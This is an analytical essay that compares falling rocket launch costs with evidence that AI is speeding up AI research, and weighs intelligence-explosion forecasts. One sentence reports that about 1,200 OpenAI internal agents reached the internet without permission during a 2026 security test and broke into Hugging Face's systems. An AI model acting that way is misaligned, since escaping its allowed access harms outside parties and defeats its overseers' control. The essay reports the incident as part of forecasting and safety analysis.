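Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on more than 4,400 launches since 1960. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of launching a kilogram to low orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. It stayed roughly level until the early 1990s, then fell to $3,868 by 2025. These figures are estimates of the cost of building and preparing a rocket, excluding development. They are based on the maximum load each rocket could carry, so the cost per kilogram actually flown was higher.

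Over the whole period, costs fell by an average of 2.9 percent a year. To apply the measure that AI Impacts uses for discontinuities, any drop in cost can be converted into years of progress at that rate:

years of progress = ln(old cost/new cost) / 0.0294

A rate of 2.9 percent a year is 0.0294 as a continuous rate. If the drop was abrupt, subtracting the time it actually took gives the discontinuity.

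| Change | Cost per kilogram | Years of progress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average, about 1990 to 2025 | $20,000 to $3,868 | 56 | 35 years |
| SpaceX's comparison for Falcon 9 | $18,500 to $2,700 | 65 | Not a single step |
| Starship at Terzi and Nicoli's estimate | $3,868 to $1,000 | 46 | Not yet achieved |
| Starship at SpaceX's goal | $3,868 to $185 | 103 | Not yet achieved |

The world average is 21 years ahead of the trend, but it gained this lead over 35 years. A moderate discontinuity, defined as ten years or more, would require eleven years of progress in one year, or a fall of 28 percent. Even if the whole drop from $20,000 had come after 2010, the average fall would have been only about 10 percent a year. The fall in one year could have been much larger than this average, but nothing in the history of Falcon 9 suggests that, because SpaceX improved the rocket and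 its reuse gradually.

The apparent discontinuity of about 65 years in the second row rests on a questionable comparison. SpaceX's prospectus, citing NASA, says that the first Falcon 9 cut the launch cost per kilogram to $2,700 in 2010 from a historical average of $18,500. But the 2010 version could lift only about ten tonnes and sold for around $50 million, or about $5,000 per kilogram. The $2,700 figure fits the more powerful version that flew several years later. The $18,500 average included some very expensive rockets, and the Saturn V had come close to $5,000 four decades earlier.

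The answer also depends on which past trend one extends. Costs hardly fell from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and if that trend had continued, they would never have reached today's average. In the 1960s they fell by more than 11 percent a year, and at that rate they would have reached today's average around 1985, forty years earlier than they did. Terzi and Nicoli's statistical test finds a break in 2010, after which costs fell faster. The record so far is best described as a stalled trend that became a steep one. The change in the price customers pay is even smaller.

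Starship could change this. On 28 September 2026 it reached orbit for the first time and released working Starlink satellites, although one engine on each stage shut down early and the booster came down in the sea (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). If SpaceX can soon fly it for $1,000 per kilogram, the drop from today's average price would count as a moderate discontinuity. At the company's goal of $185, the drop would be on the border of a large one. Both comparisons set one new rocket against an average of all rockets, which makes the drop look larger, and both prices depend on SpaceX routinely reusing the upper stage.

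### Why cheap launches do not run away

A better rocket cannot design its successor, as a better AI might. Cutting the cost of a launch helped SpaceX get more or cleverer engineers only by earning it money to hire them. The company did learn from flying, because engineers can take apart a booster that comes back and see which parts have worn. They could not do this when boosters fell into the ocean.

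A weaker loop runs through demand. Cheaper launches attract more cargo, more cargo means more experience and busier factories, and these make launches cheaper again. Terzi and Nicoli find that costs fall by 21.2 percent with each doubling of Q, the total payload capacity launched so far. In symbols, cost is proportional to Q^(−b), with b = 0.34. Suppose that price follows cost and that demand per year is proportional to price^(−e), so that a 1 percent cut in price raises demand by about e percent. Then

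dQ/dt = constant × Q^(be)

This is the same kind of equation as Moravec's, so growth runs away only if be is above 1. How strongly customers would have to respond depends on which rate of learning continues:

| Costs measured across | Fall per doubling | b | e needed for a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rockets since 1960 | 21.2% | 0.34 | Above 2.9 |
| All rockets since the Cold War | 44% | 0.84 | Above 1.2 |
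| One family of rockets since the Cold War | 8% | 0.12 | Above 8 |

The second row makes a runaway look quite possible. But Terzi and Nicoli find that over the last three decades, customers' moves to cheaper rockets lowered the average more than learning within a rocket family did. Those savings run out once nearly everyone uses the cheapest rocket, and SpaceX already carries most of the world's cargo. After that, only new designs can sustain the fast rate, and people have to produce them. SpaceX needed more than ten years to get from its first booster landing to Starship's first orbit. If only experience with one design remains, a 1 percent price cut would have to raise demand by more than 8 percent to sustain a runaway, which is hard to imagine for long.

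SpaceX has strengthened the loop by becoming its own largest customer. Starlink and related services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, more than SpaceX spent on developing Starship, which is meant to launch bigger Starlink satellites. This resembles Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which cheaper computing attracts more money for improving it. SpaceX's loop works even if outside customers never pay less for launches, but it stops once people have as much satellite internet as they are willing to pay for.

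The forecasts of the lowest launch prices therefore depend on much greater demand for launches. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes prices of $200 per kilogram or less as plausible by the mid-2030s, but the necessary growth as unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX also launch large fleets of satellites. It suggests AI computing in orbit as one source of demand. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) calculates that experience and scale could bring the cost down to $30 per kilogram in thirty years if Starship flew eight times a day, carrying 150 tonnes each time. Those flights would have about ninety times the capacity of all the rockets launched in 2025.

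## The automation of AI research, 2025 and 2026

An AI system can help to design its successor, and Good's argument depends on that loop. For decades there was almost nothing to measure, but in 2026 the leading AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it depends on what those models counted as leading a piece of work.

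AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and people had done the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would have gone only 35 percent faster. In practice, AI also helps with work that people lead. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. But writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and nobody knows how much of that code people would have written without AI.

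In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI examined research tasks that its staff had given to its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46 percent of them unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for serving models.

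Staff chose which tasks to hand over to agents, and that could bias the trend either way. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. Researchers also learn which tasks suit an agent, which raises the success rate. Failed attempts also take up staff time, because somebody has to notice that they failed.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing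 ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main finding.

Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's figure, because Claude models supplied the ratings, although they were judging who led a project rather than how good it was. The three measures are reasonably consistent if AI can now carry out many well-defined research steps but is still weak at choosing the steps and judging the outcome.

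### Whether research has sped up

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had made Anthropic's research faster. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

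METR's researchers also looked at training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively credit AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and think other causes mattered more in late 2025.

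The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, it ranges from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. It falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR attributes so much of the acceleration to AI. METR accepts no fees from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

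If AI had doubled the overall pace of progress, it would have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on algorithms. Training compute kept to its old trend, so better algorithms had to supply all the extra progress, and must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.
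2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, and going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. After several months it might be ten times the old amount.

Cotra compares the result to every researcher having ten days to work for each day that passes outside. Giving each researcher ten assistants would achieve less, because people who work in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another.

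The first step is sound. If training compute grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, doubling the combined rate while compute stays on trend requires algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast. The second step is more fragile because it assumes that progress rises with labour to the power of 0.5. Making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about five times as much labour if the power is 0.7, but 39 times as much if it is 0.3. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to her estimate. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people answer such questions inaccurately.

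Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatically accelerated progress" as a warning sign, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

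### Fast progress in some fields, little effect on GDP

In a few fields, AI has recently done work that it could not have done a short time before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists several examples. AI systems have proved that solutions to a version of the equations for fluid flow can reach infinity in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

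In all these fields, a computer can check much of the work quickly, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches without waiting for a laboratory or a customer. A proof is either complete or not, so a system that improves steadily will fail at a problem for years and then solve it. The date of a single proof is therefore weak evidence about whether mathematical ability improved suddenly.

The effects have been smaller where other people have to use the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. A 30 percent rise in releases is what one would expect if writing code made up a little over a third of the work of a release and the rest, such as deciding what the program should do, testing it and finding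 people who want it, got no faster.

The effect on the whole economy is smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when the accompanying stock market boom is included. The construction boom is among the largest in peacetime, but most of the money is spent on imports. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

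These figures count against the view that AI has already transformed the economy. They are much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which would start inside a few companies. National statistics, like Nordhaus's tests, would show it only after it had spread.

### The case for an explosion

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research completely. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity. The paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), argues that the resulting feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or less.

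Forecasters begin with the number of researchers, which is a few thousand at a leading AI company. If an AI system matched the best of them and cost about as much to run as today's best models, the company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. An improvement to the underlying model would reach every copy at once. AI research is also easier to automate than chemistry or manufacturing, because programs run immediately and test scores come back quickly.

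Whether these machine researchers set off an explosion depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling the total research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Because more efficient software supplies more machine researchers, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. In Jones's equation, r is λ/β, while Ord's exponent is 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β.

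The paper's central estimates of r, based on the history of three areas of AI, range from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research were fully automated and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These figures come from an account of the paper by 董 (Dong Jing) on a Chinese business news site, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

The consequences differ greatly across the range from 1.2 to 1.9. The table is for a case where machines do all the research, computing power stays fixed, no work is duplicated, and software efficiency starts out tripling each year.

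| Returns (r) | Change in the pace of progress | Time taken | Software gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10 times as fast | 1.7 years | 130 times |
| 1.5 | 10 times as fast | 2.5 years | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 10 times as fast | 4.9 years | 1 million times |
| 1.0 | None | | |
| 0.8 | Half as fast | 3.6 years | 16 times |

At the low end, software would have to become a million times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and software efficiency might reach its limits before then. The time in the second row also depends on the starting pace, and would shrink from two and a half years to less than eight months if automation immediately made research three times as fast.

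*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the uncertainty is very large. Past data also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so some of what looks like a high return to research may have come from bigger experiments.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has modelled the same loop with computing power held fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the outcome depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The model gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.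 A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that many of the inputs are guesses, and that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI laboratories. The model is useful for showing which unknowns matter, but its percentages are only as reliable as those guesses.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century of technological progress will probably fit into ten years, because the amount of thinking that AI can do grows more than twentyfold a year. This forecast depends on more than the claim about AI software does, because it covers all technology, including drugs, machines and power stations that have to work outside a computer.

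Chan and colleagues do not think an intelligence explosion is certain or has begun. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists obstacles they name, including limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Chan and colleagues also report tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both dates are within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030.

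### Diminishing returns, and what they leave open

Thorstad raised two objections in 2024 besides diminishing returns. One essential part that resists improvement can hold back everything else, and performance on many tasks has risen only at a steady rate while the computing power behind it grew exponentially. These objections are to sustained acceleration and are compatible with a good deal of fast progress.

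The objection from diminishing returns is weaker than it looks, because an r above 1 already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much total research as the one before, but it also supplies twice as many machine researchers, so the loop still speeds up. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a little over four doublings, while chips improved by about 21 doublings if each took two years. That implies an r of about 5. Chips did not trigger an intelligence explosion because they could not do the research and factories had to make each new generation.

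*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) made a similar case from more recent data. Yearly spending on AI research had risen about fivefold since 2020, while the gain in scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. El Louadi also saw no turning point in overall AI progress up to the third quarter of 2025. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from about October 2025, so the earlier trend would have been a poor guide to the following year even if El Louadi described it accurately.

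Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a fifth of a research project's time goes on experiments that cannot run any faster, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it at most five times as fast. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Researchers can try new ideas on small models first, but some ideas work only at a large scale. Millions of automated researchers would also have to share the same chips, and Chan and colleagues expect that good natural data may run short after 2028.

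The effect of the chip shortage depends on how well extra labour can replace extra experiments. If the two matter equally at first, and labour then rises tenfold while computing power stays the same, research goes 3.2 times as fast under the square-root rule that Cotra used. If labour is a worse substitute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, the same increase in labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could no more than double its speed.

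METR's finding is relevant here. If Anthropic's algorithms have improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast since October 2025, the last of these models is already wrong, unless Anthropic also gave its experiments much more computing power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws a similar but more careful conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers how far the report changes his view of each:

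- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index produced far more labour than he expected.
- **More labour adds to the total research effort.** Here he changed his mind only slightly. The finding counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra computing power, but not against the view that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.
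- **More effort produces better AI.** He thinks this stage is a bit stronger than he believed, since some of the recent progress may have come from AI becoming easier to improve.

Davidson thinks an explosion is now more likely but "far from inevitable". Cotra says that a naive extrapolation from the same report leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is also more alarmed than Davidson, and points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR considered only the next twelve months, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. A bottleneck that capped research at five times the old pace would be hard to detect while research is going only twice as fast. Davidson's position fits the evidence better, because one year of doubled progress cannot show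 whether the next doubling will come as easily.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be delayed because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They distinguish this process from the invention of AI methods and from the development of products that use them. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors, for example, gained little for decades, until they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers. On this view, AI may change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, giving people time to adapt.

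The programming study and Furman's estimates are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Hospitals, courts and power companies have good reasons to test a new system before they rely on it, even if it uses a more capable model.

Those who expect an explosion reply that AI research can avoid most of this delay. Anthropic can use Claude to improve Claude without first persuading an outside institution, such as a hospital, to adopt it. The system's developers are also its users, so they can try a new version the day it is ready, and they answer to few outside regulators. METR's results support this reply, since research at Anthropic appears to have sped up while national productivity hardly changed.

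Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a laboratory gets quick feedback only on what it can test. A model could improve quickly on benchmarks and still be bad at running a hospital, because the knowledge it lacks comes from years of use in hospitals. Epoch's results fit this answer, since two models that scored alike on benchmarks differed by 17 points on real work.

The two sides are partly describing different things. AI research could accelerate enormously while the rest of the economy adapts over decades, at least until machines can do most of the adapting. But slow adoption would not make faster AI research safe, because a system can break into computers before the wider economy adopts it. During a security test in 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

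### A series of changes instead of one step

DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, starts from the arrival of human-level AI, where most forecasts of it stop. The paper calls human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system more capable than large organisations of people. Genewein and colleagues consider four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models and more computing power, a new kind of AI, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive self-improvement. More than one could happen at once.

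They first extend existing trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that people can run today, they could then run more copies than there are human beings.

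Falling costs would matter even if the best models stopped improving. If investment levels off but better hardware and algorithms still cut the cost of a given task fourfold each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $240,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that now requires one of the largest AI companies. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with the spread of cheap mechanical power.

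They therefore doubt that human-level AI would be a single transformative step. If the trends behind it continue, it will be one point in a longer development, and they think "a series of transformative societal changes" across many areas of science and technology may be a better description. Recursive self-improvement could make growth hyperbolic for a time. But they agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and they expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S-curve long before it reached infinity, though nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

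This is more plausible than a single break, and it resembles Sterling's prediction of several singularities on different schedules. It is also hard to refute, because nearly any future with fast progress contains a series of changes. The distinction may matter little to someone who lives through five of them in two years. The figures also depend on the trends continuing, and a shortage of chips, land or electricity for data centres could slow the growth in computing power within a few years. Genewein and colleagues say only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", and they recommend measuring how far AI has automated AI research.

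### Telling a discontinuity from fast progress

By AI Impacts' measure, the acceleration at Anthropic is far from a discontinuity. If the company made two years of progress in one year, it is one year ahead of the old trend, and a moderate discontinuity requires ten. Even in the scenario where a year's progress takes five weeks, a whole year at that pace would put AI about nine years ahead. If new models came out every three months, each would add a little over two years to that lead. A discontinuity would require one model to exceed its predecessor by more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

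AI could therefore go through an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity in this technical sense. The difference may be small for people with a few months to prepare, but a smooth acceleration gives warning because, unlike a jump, it shows up in the data while it is happening.

It is harder to tell a one-time speed-up from an acceleration that feeds itself. Companies that adopt a good tool speed up once, then stay at the new speed. The table measures progress in years at the pre-October 2025 rate.

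| What to measure | One-time speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in each year from October 2025 | 2, 2, 2 | For example 2, 4, 8 |
| Progress if computing power stops growing | Falls back | Keeps speeding up |
| Gains when successive models do the same research with the same budget | Similar, or shrinking | Growing |
| Time from one generation of models to the next | Stays the same | Gets shorter at first |

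The third row describes the most direct test. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI system from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A system can keep getting better while its improver stays the same, so higher scores do not prove that the system has become better at producing improvements. To test for this, researchers could give an old model and a new one the same AI system to improve, with the same computing power and deadline. If each new generation improved that system more than the last one did, the models would be getting better at producing improvements.

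The fourth row is less decisive because Ord showed that growth can keep accelerating after the generation time has reached its minimum. A steady interval between models would therefore rule out a mathematical singularity but not an explosion.

The abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score can barely rise, so an acceleration could look like a plateau. The companies have private tests and records of how they use their computers, but they have commercial reasons to hide them. Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to require reports on how far they have automated research, how fast their models improve and where their research money goes.

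So far, the public evidence covers one year at one company and fits either column of the table. If Anthropic's progress doubled again by October 2027 while its computing power stayed on trend, a one-time speed-up would be an unlikely explanation.
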